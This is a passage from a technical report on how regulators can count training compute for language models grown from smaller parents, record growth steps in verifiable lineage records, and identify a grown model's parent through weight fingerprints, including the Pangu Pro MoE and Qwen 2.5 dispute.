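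Under this approach, the total for the 16-billion-parameter model depends on where its parent came from. It is 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP if the developer trained the parent privately, and 9.6 × 10²² FLOP if the developer downloaded it from an unrelated company. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer might release a half-finished model and then continue from it as if it were someone else's. They suggest that regulators may want to count a developer's own recent open releases, such as those from the six months before development starts. They also define a developer to include organisations that formally work together.

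The exemption helps measure how much a developer has added to what was already public. But the AI Act's threshold is meant to indicate how capable a model is, and a model is no less capable because its parent was freely available. The Commission's rule is therefore better for that purpose. It is harder to apply when records are poor, as they are for many open models, but two published numbers can be enough for an estimate, as with the 8-billion-parameter parent.

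Casper and colleagues also want laws to set separate thresholds for compute and for money spent, so that an error in one measure does not undermine both thresholds. Separate thresholds are sensible in general but do little for grown models. In the first case, a developer that downloads the parent model pays nothing for 88% of the compute, so a cost threshold would miss that share.

Their most useful proposal here is an itemised report. For each activity, the developer would describe its purpose, explain any use of open resources, justify estimates and exemptions, and show the calculation. Erben and colleagues add the details a regulator would need for each phase, including the hardware, its rate of use, the length of training and the number of active parameters. The core of such a report could be very short for the first case.

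| Item | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's pretraining | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | parent's published figures |
| Building the larger weights | 16 billion | none | negligible | copying only |
| Training after growth | 16 billion | 1 trillion | 9.6 × 10²² | developer's own logs |
| Total | | | 8.2 × 10²³ | |

Separate lines let a regulator apply any of these rules without asking for a new count. The Commission's cumulative figure is the last line, which is all a single total would provide. The one-third test compares the third line with the first. Casper and colleagues' exemption removes the first line if the parent was open.

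### Checking a declared total

Erben and colleagues recommend that providers estimate their compute in two ways, from the model's parameters and tokens and from the hardware. The hardware estimate is

C = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × average utilisation

Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. On chips with that peak, running at 40% of it, the training after growth in the first case would need about 67,000 chip-hours, or a little under three days on 1,024 chips. The parent would have needed 500,000 chip-hours, or about 20 days on the same chips.

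In 23 cases where both kinds of estimate were available, they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues propose taking the geometric mean of the two. (In their annex they call for the harmonic mean instead, but for a gap of this size the two means differ by less than 2%.) A large discrepancy would give the regulator reason to ask for more detail.

This comparison works well for checking one training run, but not a model's whole history. For the run after growth, both methods would correctly give about 9.6 × 10²² FLOP. They would agree because both cover the same three days, but neither covers the 20 days before. To check the whole history, the regulator has to repeat the comparison for each stage, which it can do only if it knows how many stages there were.

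Cloud companies could supply independent evidence, since they already record much of what their customers run. Erben and colleagues consider this technically feasible but legally difficult, because about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. The records would also be arranged by customer and date. If one company trained the parent in 2024 and another grew it in 2026, the records of each job could be complete and accurate without showing that both contributed to the same model.

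Another of their suggestions, checking declared compute against test performance, is more sensitive to inherited training. Performance on standard tests tends to rise with training compute, so a regulator can estimate roughly how much compute a model's scores would normally require. A model with a declared total of 9.6 × 10²² FLOP that performed like one trained with eight times as much would stand out. Unusually good data or distillation could produce the same result, and if the parent's training carried over poorly, the model's scores might not be unusually high for its declared compute. An outlier therefore gives a regulator grounds to ask where the starting weights came from, but the regulator then has to find the answer in the developer's records or the weights themselves.

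## Recording the growth step in a checkpoint's lineage

A lineage record lists a model's ancestor checkpoints and the steps between them. Researchers have worked out how an outside verifier can check such a record for ordinary training without repeating the whole run. Their methods assume that the model's shape stays the same, so a growth step needs its own kind of entry and its own check.

### Checking a training transcript

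The approach goes back to *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), in which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed that developers prove they trained a model by keeping a log of the work. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit adapts it for governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs. The developer keeps a training transcript containing the settings and random seeds, the training data in order of use, and the checkpoints saved during training. Each checkpoint must include any optimizer state, because the verifier will resume training from that checkpoint.

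The verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, it loads the earlier checkpoint, trains it on the stated data and compares the result with the later one. Small hardware differences keep the two from matching exactly, so the verifier needs a tolerance. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the mismatch relative to how far the weights moved. If W₀ and W₁ are the reported checkpoints and Ŵ₁ is the verifier's result, then

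error = ‖Ŵ₁ − W₁‖ / [½(‖Ŵ₁ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)]

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers. Take a toy model with four weights: an embedding, two layers with one weight each, and an output weight.

W₀ = (0.8, 0.5, −0.25, 2)

W₁ = (0.8, 0.53, −0.21, 2)

The weights moved by √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. If the verifier's result has 0.5305 in place of 0.53, it is 0.0005 away from W₁, and the error is about 1% of the distance the weights moved.

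Re-running every segment would take as much compute as the original training, so Choi and colleagues add a test that takes less compute and uses only the model's losses. A language model does slightly better on text it has just been trained on than on comparable unseen text. This advantage fades as training continues, so it should be largest at the checkpoint right after the segment containing that text. They found this pattern in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and in the open Pythia models. Testing 1% of the data in every segment takes about 1.3% of the original training compute, and the verifier can then re-run any segments that look suspicious.

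A transcript's starting weights must also be verifiable, since a developer could otherwise pass off trained weights as untrained ones. Choi and colleagues require random starting weights generated from a seed, and they derive the seed from a hash of the training data. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file gives a different hash. The verifier can regenerate the starting weights to confirm that they contain no earlier training. Shavit proposes a similar rule because a developer could otherwise split the compute count of one long run by reporting it as several short ones, each starting where the last ended.

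To protect trade secrets, Shavit suggests that the developer hand over only hashes at first, and that the re-runs take place on a cluster of chips that both sides trust. The developer's main burden is storage, because a single checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes. None of these tests mathematically proves that a developer is honest, and Choi and colleagues describe theirs as an opening proposal.

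### Where a change of shape breaks the check

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the formal definition behind these methods. A log is valid if, at every step, the distance between the reported weights and the recomputed ones is at most ε, for some measure of distance on the parameter space. The definition uses a single parameter space, so every checkpoint must have the same number of weights in the same arrangement. A similar design from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, described in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), makes this assumption explicit by recording the architecture, the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer once and holding them fixed for the whole run.

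Suppose the developer of the toy model now stacks its two layers:

parent: (0.8, 0.53, −0.21, 2)

grown model: (0.8, 0.53, −0.21, 0.53, −0.21, 2)

The parent has four weights and the grown model has six, so the distance between them is undefined. Padding the parent with two zeros where the new layers go would give a distance of √(0.53² + 0.21²) ≈ 0.57, more than eleven times the movement in the training segment. An honest growth step would then look like a serious irregularity, because a sudden jump in the weights is one of the signs that someone has joined two unrelated runs. The distance would also mean little, because it depends on where the zeros go.

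The rule about random starting weights also fails, because the grown model's starting weights come mostly from the parent's training and can't be generated from a seed.

The test based on losses should still work on a grown model, because a loss is a single number whatever the model's shape. After a function-preserving step, the grown model has exactly the parent's loss on every text, so it should show the same temporary advantage on the text that the parent saw last. Stacking changes the model's output, so some of the advantage may disappear. Choi and colleagues did not try the test on grown models, so these are only reasonable expectations.

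### An entry for the growth step

None of these definitions includes an entry for a change in the model's shape. The entry described here is a proposal based on their parts and on how growth operators work, not an established standard.

Under the proposal, the verifier can apply the growth operator to the parent and compare the result directly with the grown model the developer reported, because those two models have the same shape, unlike the parent and the grown model. The verifier needs the following information to recompute and compare the model.

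| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Parent | Hash of the parent checkpoint, with its training step and token count |
| Operator | Hash of the code, and every setting, such as the order of the copied layers |
| Randomness | Seed, random number generator and software version |
| Number format | Format of the weights before and after growth, and the point at which rounding happens |
| Optimizer state | Whether the developer copied, converted or discarded it, including Adam's step count |
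| Schedule | Learning rate and position in the training data when training resumes |
| Compute | Operations used by the growth operator itself, if it needed any training |
| Result | Hash of the grown model and its optimizer state before the first training step |

For the toy model, the operator's only setting is the layer order 1-2-1-2, and the seed stays blank because stacking is not random. The verifier hashes the parent file to confirm its identity, then builds the six-weight model and hashes it too. If the second hash matches the one in the entry, the grown model is exactly what the developer declared. The six-weight model then becomes the first checkpoint of a new transcript, and the verifier can check the training after growth in the usual way.

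The entry should include the optimizer state because it affects the first re-run after growth. If the developer discarded Adam's averages and restarted its step count, the first change to each weight is about as large as the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. A verifier who copied the parent's averages instead would take a different first step and might wrongly conclude that the developer had misreported the training.

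Checking the growth step takes very little compute compared with re-running training. To check that an 8-billion-parameter model was doubled by stacking, a verifier reads about 16 gigabytes of weights (two bytes per weight), writes about 32 gigabytes and computes a hash. Including the optimizer state adds data to copy but requires no training.

A verifier should therefore re-run every growth step instead of leaving it to random sampling. Berghoff calculates the chance that sampling misses false segments as roughly

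p ≈ exp(−a × v / m)

where a is the number of false segments, v the number checked and m the total. With 5 false segments among 2,500 and 50 checked, the chance of missing all of them is about 90%. A growth step is a single transition, so the same sample would include it only 2% of the time, even though it may account for most of the model's inherited compute.

The rule about starting weights can then be broadened to let a run begin either from random weights that the verifier can regenerate or from the result of a growth entry, provided that the parent's run meets the same condition. Following the entries backwards should eventually lead to a random start on every branch.

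### LightningLM's growth commands

The published recipe for LightningLM comes close to such an entry. Shravan gives a command for each growth step, naming the source checkpoint and the rule for building the larger model. For the last step, from 20 to 460 experts, the command specifies the fraction of each expert's neurons to reset (half), the amount of noise to add to the router, and the seed (1337). Shravan notes that exactly reproducing the first growth step, which assigns random halves of a feed-forward block to experts, requires the original seed. With any other seed, the same method would produce different experts.

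The step number matters as well. Shravan tested different layer orders on a checkpoint from step 88,981 of the second stage, while that stage was still running, then applied the chosen order to the checkpoint from step 101,000. A record naming only "the 5-billion-parameter model" could refer to either checkpoint. They differ by about 1.6 billion training tokens, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 12% of the stage's compute.

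LightningLM's records also show where a recipe falls short of a checkable entry. The script for the depth step is a later reconstruction, and some settings that changed during training survive only in notes. The evidence that the first three released models are the right checkpoints is their file sizes, which match the published parameter counts to within 0.004%. No one had yet compared hashes when the report appeared. File size is weak evidence, because in Shravan's own loading failure a partly random model had the expected size. The result hash should therefore come from the weights in memory after loading, since those are the weights that training will change.

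### Rounding, noise and learned operators

Plain stacking only copies numbers, so a verifier can reproduce it exactly. Many other operators do arithmetic whose result can depend on when the software rounds. Suppose a neuron with an outgoing weight of 1.0045 becomes three copies, each with a third of that weight. The model uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Dividing first and then rounding gives 0.3340. Rounding first gives 1.0078, and dividing that by three gives 0.3359. Both results follow the same formula, but their hashes differ. Halving a weight avoids the problem because binary formats can normally divide by two without rounding.

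If the hashes don't match, the verifier can still compare the two models weight by weight. Differences no larger than the format's rounding error would suggest a harmless difference in software. The developer and verifier should agree on this tolerance before the check.

A change of number format may need its own entry even when the model does not grow. LightningLM's largest model kept its experts in a compressed format during training, with small trained matrices beside them. Shravan later merged the two into ordinary 16-bit weights for release, so the released file has a different hash from the training checkpoint even though no training took place between them.

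Noise is easy to reproduce if the developer recorded the seed, the generator and the software version. If not, what the verifier can still establish depends on the operator. HyperCloning's noise cancels between neighbouring blocks of the widened matrix, so adding two blocks recovers the parent's matrix without the seed, apart from rounding:

(W/2 + η) + (W/2 − η) = W

The noise in Mallik and colleagues' operator doesn't cancel, but the verifier can subtract the parent's weights, scaled by 0.4 as in the operator, and check whether the remainder has the declared size and no obvious pattern. This is weaker evidence, because a remainder that looks like noise could still contain something else. Saving a copy of the grown model before training preserves the starting point for later checks, but it doesn't replace the missing seed.

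Operators that must themselves be trained, such as LiGO, need two checks. If the developer saves LiGO's fitted matrices, the verifier can apply them to the parent and compare the result, as with any other operator. The fitting is a short training run with its own data and settings, so the verifier can also check it through an ordinary transcript and add its compute to the total. LESA uses a singular value decomposition, for which two software libraries can return equally correct answers with opposite signs. The developer can avoid this problem by saving the decomposition along with the trained network.

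A model built from several parents, such as a mixture of separately trained models, needs a hash for each parent and a list of which weights came from each. SOLAR combines two trimmed copies of the same parent, so its entry would contain one parent hash and two ranges of layers. A model that only generated training text belongs in the data record, because none of its weights were copied.

### Training Witnesses and SciCheck

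Two systems published in 2026 make transcript checking more practical, but neither allows a model to change shape within a certified run.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that reduces the need to store full checkpoints. It records a compact summary of the weights before and after every update, along with hashes of the data and the optimizer state. During training, it replays a random 1% of updates to confirm that each follows from the declared procedure. A verifier can later check the resulting certificate with little computation. Liu and Sharma tested the software on models from 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest model, it made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory.

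The certificate begins with a root record that fixes the starting weights, the optimizer state and one update function for the entire run. After that, the summary at the end of each update must match the summary at the start of the next. Growth between two updates would break this match. The summaries also depend on the model's shape, because the software computes them by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed matrix of matching size. A widened weight matrix would no longer fit its fixed matrix, and an added layer would have no fixed matrix assigned.

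A developer could instead produce one certificate for the parent and another for the grown model. Liu and Sharma's verifier takes the starting weights as an input, and the protocol does not require them to be random. The second certificate could therefore begin from the grown model's starting weights, but it would not show where they came from. A growth entry would link the parent's final checkpoint to those weights. Liu and Sharma do not propose this arrangement, though their system seems well suited to it.

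*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for scientists who want others to verify a result. Before a run, the scientist posts a blueprint that fixes the dataset, architecture, settings and procedure. During training, the scientist commits to the checkpoints by posting a hash after each pass through the data. The verifier re-runs ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps each and compares the training statistics with those from its own reference run.

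In tests on three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, re-running segments accounted for most of the detection. If a fraction s of a run is fabricated and the verifier checks k segments, the chance that the run passes is about (1 − s)ᵏ. For s = 0.1 and k = 10, that is 35%, and the measured rates were between 31% and 47%. No run passed when half its training was fabricated. Because of the reference run, the system needs 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model again, so in its present form it would be impractical for a large language model.

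SciCheck's blueprint allows one architecture per run, so a grown model would need a second blueprint. SciCheck also records 13 numbers per step plus one for each layer it tracks, so adding tracked layers makes the record longer, and the verifier's statistical model no longer fits it.

Nguyen and colleagues also point out that SciCheck does not yet require the segments to form one continuous run that ends at the submitted model. They suggest checking that each segment's final weights match the next one's starting weights. For a grown model, this check would fail at the growth step unless the verifier first applied the recorded operator to the parent.

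### Adding compute over a family tree

Once the entries link every stage, calculating a model's cumulative training compute is a matter of listing the distinct stages in its ancestry and adding their compute:

C(model) = sum of c(stage), counting each stage once

Suppose a developer trains a parent model P and grows it into two models, X and Y. The developer then combines X and Y into a mixture of experts, Z, and trains Z further.

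| Model | Compute of its own stage (10²² FLOP) | Stages in its ancestry | Cumulative compute (10²² FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | P | 100 |
| X | 30 | P, X | 130 |
| Y | 50 | P, Y | 150 |
| Z | 20 | P, X, Y, Z | 200 |

Adding the cumulative figures of X and Y to Z's own training would give 300, because it would count P twice. P counts towards both X's total and Y's, but only once towards Z's total and once towards the developer's, both of which are 200. The record therefore has to list the stages as well as the totals.

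If a developer grows a model from a checkpoint in the middle of a run, only the part of that run before the checkpoint counts toward the grown model's compute total. The developer can record this by splitting the run into two stages at that checkpoint. Models from different companies can also share an ancestor, and matching hashes would reveal this even if the companies gave the ancestor different names.

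Shravan's records are detailed enough to estimate LightningLM's total training compute. The estimate in the table uses the formula 6PD, where P is the number of active parameters and D is the number of steps times the tokens per step.

| Stage | Steps | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense seed | 129,002 | 16.9 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| First mixture | 101,000 | 13.2 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
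| Deeper mixture | 66,048 | 30 to 32 billion | 7.1 to 7.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Final model | 5,161 | 2.7 billion | at most 1.0 × 10²⁰ |

The total is about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the final stage accounts for no more than about 8% of it. A count that began with the 119-billion-parameter model would therefore miss over nine-tenths of its training. (The estimate leaves out the compute used to select training text in the second stage. The last figure is an upper limit because the experts' weights were frozen.)

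The same records show how a developer can use more compute than goes into the released model. In the final stage, the checkpoint saved at step 3,009 was corrupted, so training resumed from step 2,909 and the 100 steps in between were lost. Training also continued for 23 steps after the released checkpoint. Both sets of steps count towards the compute Shravan used, as do the trials of different layer orders, but none of them are part of the released model's ancestry.

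### Ancestors missing from the record

A successful check of a growth entry shows that applying the declared operator to the declared parent produces exactly the declared grown model. With plain copying, this is very strong evidence of descent, because billions of weights have to match. The check doesn't show that the record includes everything that contributed to the parent.

How much the record could be missing depends on where it begins. If every branch leads back to random weights that the verifier can regenerate, and the sampled training segments pass their checks, an undeclared parent is unlikely. But many developers grow a model that someone else published. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) notes that released checkpoints usually lack the transcripts needed for this kind of checking. Model cards, the descriptions published alongside many models, depend on the distributor's honesty. A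 growth entry can still link the new model firmly to the published file, but the compute used to produce that file can only be estimated, and the record should label it as an estimate.

A hash identifies one exact version of a file. If someone trains the parent for even one more step before growing it, the starting file no longer matches the published hash. The record then has a gap unless the extra training has its own transcript.

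Records of chip use can help find undeclared work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a form of compute accounting in which a data centre registers what its chips have done. A verifier checks the register, partly by re-running some of the declared jobs, then assesses whether the remaining chip-hours would be enough for a large undeclared run. Shavit's proposal that chips occasionally log the weights in their memory serves a similar purpose. Both approaches would be difficult to introduce, and Scher and Thiergart think a computing facility that all parties trust would be hard to achieve.

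Even if a developer's chip accounts are complete, they might not include the parent model's training, which may have happened at another company or before the accounts began. If the developer also leaves the parent out of the lineage record, only the weights can still link the two models.

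## Recognising a grown model's parent from its weights

An examiner who has two models' weights but no lineage record can compare their weight fingerprints, which are quantities computed from a model's weights or internal activity that tend to survive further training. If the fingerprints are much more alike than those of independently trained models, the two models probably share weights. Researchers designed most of these tests for fine-tuned and renamed models, which keep their original shape. Grown models are harder to test because growth changes the shape.

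### Comparing models of different shapes

The simplest test is the cosine similarity between two models' weights, which multiplies each weight by the one at the same position in the other model. Growth breaks this pairing because some of the larger model's weights have no counterpart in the parent. It breaks the distance check on a training transcript for the same reason. Even matrices that keep their shape can change position. For example, SOLAR's layer 30 comes from Mistral 7B's layer 14, so comparing it with Mistral's layer 30 would reveal little.

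Some tools do not compare models that differ in depth or width. *Training Leaves Traces* multiplies together the matrices of each residual block and subtracts a component that training produces in all such networks. The remainder, called the centred residual signature, is specific to one model's training. On small test models, the signature perfectly separated descendants from independently trained models, but the method requires equal depth and width and otherwise returns "incompatible". *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that checks public models against a database of possible parents. For SOLAR, which is documented to descend from Mistral, the tool returned "no match", with a note that the layer counts differ. Without the note, the result would wrongly suggest that SOLAR does not descend from Mistral.

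One way around the problem is to work out which layer corresponds to which. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, start with the embedding tables, using the tokens that both models know. They find the rotation that best turns one table into the other and check how close it is to a simple reordering of columns. If n is the model's width and c measures the agreement (at most n), the probability of such agreement between unrelated models is roughly

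p = n! × e^(−c²/2)

For a model of width 896 with c = 325.9, this gives about 10^(−20,806). The method then uses the same rotation to compare the attention value matrices of every pair of layers across the two models. For SOLAR and Mistral 7B, this comparison recovered SOLAR's published construction, which is Mistral 7B's first 24 layers followed by its last 24.

Another approach summarises each matrix by its singular values, the amounts by which it stretches vectors in different directions, listed from largest to smallest. These lists can be compared even if the matrices have different shapes.

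An examiner can also run both models on the same inputs and compare their internal activity. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses a table for each model showing how similar its activity is for each pair of inputs, then compares the two tables. With 200 inputs, each table is 200 × 200 regardless of the model's width, so the two models can have different widths.

### GhostSpec step by step

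*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes GhostSpec, a method that combines singular values with layer matching. It needs no input text and uses only the attention matrices, which upcycling normally copies unchanged.

GhostSpec first multiplies the query matrices with the key matrices, and the value matrices with the output matrices. This removes differences that have no effect on the model. For instance, converting a model to another file format can reorder the rows of its query and key matrices. If a query is (1, 2) and a key is (3, 4), their product is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. Reordering them to (2, 1) and (4, 3) still gives 11.

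Each layer then has two lists of singular values. GhostSpec shortens the lists to their effective rank, a measure of how many values carry real weight. Ten equal values have an effective rank of 10, while a list with one dominant value has a rank close to 1. When comparing two layers, GhostSpec uses the smaller of their ranks, r, and rescales each shortened list to run from 0 to 1. The distance between layer i of one model and layer j of the other is the mean squared difference between the rescaled lists a and b, averaged over the two products:

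Dᵢⱼ = average of (1/r) × Σ (aₖ − bₖ)²

Suppose a parent's layer has singular values (10, 6, 2) and a layer of the grown model has (11, 6.5, 2). Both rescale to (1, 0.5, 0), so the distance between them is zero. An unrelated layer with (10, 3, 2) rescales to (1, 0.125, 0), and its distance from the parent's layer is 0.375² / 3 ≈ 0.047.

GhostSpec next pairs each layer of the shallower model with one layer of the deeper model, keeping the layers in order. It searches for the pairing with the lowest total distance, including a penalty of 0.002 for each layer skipped between partners. For SOLAR, a correct pairing could match Mistral's layers 1 to 24 with SOLAR's layers 1 to 24, skip 16 layers, and match Mistral's last eight with SOLAR's last eight. The skip could also come earlier, at any point from layer 8 onwards, because SOLAR contains the layers in between twice. The pairing therefore cannot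 show which layers the developer duplicated, but Zhang and Goldstein's map can show this by comparing every layer with every other.

Finally, GhostSpec averages the distances between the paired layers, leaving out the penalties, and converts the average d into a score:

score = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−1000 × (d − 0.00371)))

Identical models have d = 0 and score 0.976, the highest possible value. Wang and colleagues treat two models as related if they score above 0.85, which corresponds to an average distance below about 0.002. Computing the fingerprint of an 8-billion-parameter model takes a little over two minutes on one consumer graphics card, and comparing two fingerprints takes less than a second.

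### Tests on grown models

GhostSpec's main test set has 55 pairs of models, only three of which involve growth. Two of those three scored 0.976: Camelidae-8x7B, a mixture of experts upcycled from Llama 2 7B, and Chunky-Lemon-Cookie-11B, an expansion of Mistral 7B. These scores are almost at the maximum, so the models' attention spectra had hardly changed. Direct cosine similarity was only 0.02 for Camelidae but 0.90 for Chunky-Lemon-Cookie.

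Wang and colleagues tested the pairing step on the third grown model, LLaMA Pro, along with four other descendants of Llama 2 and two unrelated models. All seven differ in depth from Llama 2. The descendants' average score was 0.92 higher than the unrelated models' average, but Wang and colleagues give no separate figure for LLaMA Pro.

Comparing internal activity gave a weaker result. In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) use a technique from brain imaging to find groups of neurons that become active together, which they call functional networks. They run both models on ten Wikipedia passages and extract 64 networks from each model. They record the average activity of each network's main neurons at each token, then use rank correlation to measure how closely each network in one model rises and falls with each network in the other. The score is the highest correlation among the 4,096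 pairs, averaged over the passages. Choosing the highest raises the score of any two models, so unrelated models do not score zero.

The table shows the three pairs involving growth alongside the study's other comparisons of separately trained models.

| Pair | Relationship | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B and SOLAR 10.7B | parent and grown model | 0.574 |
| Mistral 7B and Mistral 11B | parent and grown model | 0.582 |
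| SOLAR 10.7B and Mistral 11B | grown from the same parent | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen1.5 7B | same series, different version | 0.575 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 3B | same series, different size | 0.537 |
| Llama 2 7B and Amber | same architecture, trained separately | 0.302 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B | different companies | 0.377 |

Liu and colleagues regard scores above 0.5 as strong. All three grown pairs scored above 0.5, while unrelated pairs scored between 0.17 and 0.38. However, the score for Mistral and SOLAR is no higher than the score for two versions of Qwen. A score of this size therefore suggests a common developer or training recipe but doesn't establish that one model contains the other's weights.

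The two grown models also resemble each other more than either resembles Mistral 7B. An examiner who tested SOLAR against Mistral 7B and Mistral 11B and took the higher-scoring model as the parent would wrongly choose Mistral 11B. Zhang and Goldstein faced a similar difficulty when they tested the upcycled Qwen1.5-MoE against the dense Qwen1.5-1.8B and found a match with p = 10^(−361,049). Qwen names the earlier Qwen-1.8B as the parent, so the match may be with a close relative rather than the parent. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their method can't yet identify which of several related models is the closest.

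These methods have passed many more tests on models that kept their shape or shrank than on models that grew. Liu and colleagues obtained 0.949 for Llama 2 7B and its chat version, and between 0.50 and 0.97 for models after pruning half their parameters. GhostSpec scored 0.965 on a version of Llama 2 retrained after losing 70% of its weights. Bin Adil and Aamir compared Mistral 7B with a copy compressed to about four bits per weight and found a cosine similarity of 0.998, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. Zhang and Goldstein made no errors on LeaFBench, a standard set of model pairs, but it contains no scaled-up models, so they chose additional models themselves. These results are weak evidence of how well the methods work on grown models, because fine-tuning and compression change numbers within a fixed structure and pruning removes parts of it, while growth adds parts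 that can then learn something new.

### Width expansion and long training

None of these studies tests a model whose developer widened it. The nearest cases are models that were made narrower. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which also reduced its width, and Zhang and Goldstein matched the two with p = 10^(−6,918). They compared the embeddings and found that about half the columns had survived.

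The algebra of HyperCloning suggests that GhostSpec would recognise a widened model at first. Without noise, HyperCloning replaces a weight matrix W with a block matrix made of four copies of W/2, which has the same singular values as W, followed by zeros. The same holds for the products that GhostSpec uses, apart from a constant factor that the rescaling removes. The zeros do not affect the effective rank, so the distance between the widened model and its parent would be zero.

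It is much less clear whether the match would last. The singular values of HyperCloning's widened matrices came to resemble those of a model trained from random weights, so they may not be a reliable way to identify a parent. The largest singular values might still be distinctive, but finding out would require testing widened models at several points in their later training.

Evidence on very long training is also thin for grown models. Liu and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama 2 7B with Llemma, a relative trained on about 700 billion further tokens, and got a score of 0.833. Training length did not determine the score, since Vicuna, another relative, scored only 0.596 after just 370 million further tokens. Zhang and Goldstein report very strong matches after trillions of further tokens, but they don't give token counts for the grown models in their comparison. They explain that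 a match might last because rotating a model's internal coordinates consistently throughout the network leaves its output and loss unchanged, so the gradient never pushes the weights in that direction. This argument is only approximate for most language models, because they are trained with Adam, which does not follow the gradient exactly.

### Setting a threshold

A similarity score means little without scores for models known to be unrelated. modelDNA's primary signal is a curve of the standard deviation of the attention weights across layers. Curves from unrelated models typically have a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.7, while those from a parent and its descendant exceed 0.9, so a correlation of 0.6 is not evidence of descent. Bin Adil and Aamir took these ranges from the HonestAGI paper that accused Huawei of copying Qwen, so the ranges are not an independent check on that accusation.

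Bin Adil and Aamir also tested their complete tool, which combines this correlation with three other signals to estimate the probability of a match. It reports a match at 0.90 or above and treats scores between 0.50 and 0.90 as inconclusive. They set the threshold high because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed match. All 13 true descendants scored at least 0.943, and none of 107 unrelated pairs scored above 0.660.

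Zero errors in 107 trials is compatible with an error rate of up to about 2.8%, at the 95% confidence level. If an examiner searched a database of 37 possible parents, as in modelDNA, and errors were independent, a 2.8% error rate would produce at least one false match for almost two-thirds of the models with no parent in the database. The true rate may be far lower, but a test of this size can't show that. An examiner who searches many candidates therefore needs a stricter threshold than one who tests a single suspected parent.

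Later work suggests the curves are less reliable than the two ranges imply. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, studied more than 110 pairs and found substantial overlap between independently developed models and models of different sizes from the same series, even with a threshold of 0.92. To compare models of different depths, they stretch the shorter curve to the length of the longer one. This suits a model grown by interpolation, whose curve should look like a stretched version of its parent's. A stacked model's curve should instead repeat part of the parent's, so stretching would line up the wrong layers.

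False matches are a particular problem for tests of internal activity. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculated CKA for two unrelated sets of random numbers, with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions, and got a score of 0.976. A corrected formula reduced it to 0.001. But with the corrected formula, every pair among seven independently trained language models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80, above the 0.5 that an earlier method had treated as the limit for unrelated models. Models with the same architectures but random weights averaged only 0.46. Training on similar text evidently leads models to respond to inputs in similar ways, whether or not they share weights.

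A safer procedure is to set a separate threshold for each suspected parent. *Training Leaves Traces* compares the parent with a group of independently trained models and accepts a match only if the suspect scores higher than all of them. With 19 comparison models, an unrelated suspect has at most a 1 in 20 chance of passing. Making this chance much smaller would require many more comparison models, which are hard to find because they must be independent of one another and few developers train large models from scratch.

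### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen 2.5

The problem of interpreting such scores became public in July 2025. Huawei had released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June. On 4 July an account called HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) on GitHub. The paper argued that Huawei had upcycled its model from Qwen 2.5 14B, a dense model from Alibaba.

The main evidence was a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' attention curves, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost. The paper also found similar patterns in the two models' feed-forward blocks, whereas these patterns differed clearly between Qwen 2.5 14B and another Qwen model. It also claimed that 13 trillion tokens of training had not erased the fingerprint, but that is not evidence of descent because it assumes that one model came from the other.

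Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and describing it as the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that HonestAGI's analysis had since disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survived.

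HonestAGI had also pointed to a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that Huawei acknowledged drawing on other open-source code. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some software, but developers often copy the code for running a model without taking its weights. A former employee also alleged that Huawei had reused elements of Qwen, according to *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a news digest from the Emerging Technology Observatory.

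The statistical case has two main weaknesses. First, a single comparison with another Qwen model cannot show how often unrelated models have similar feed-forward patterns. Second, 0.927 is well above the paper's range for unrelated pairs, but the overlap that Chen and colleagues later found makes that range doubtful. They rescaled their scores, so their 0.92 is not directly comparable with HonestAGI's 0.927, but their results still cast doubt on any verdict based on this correlation alone.

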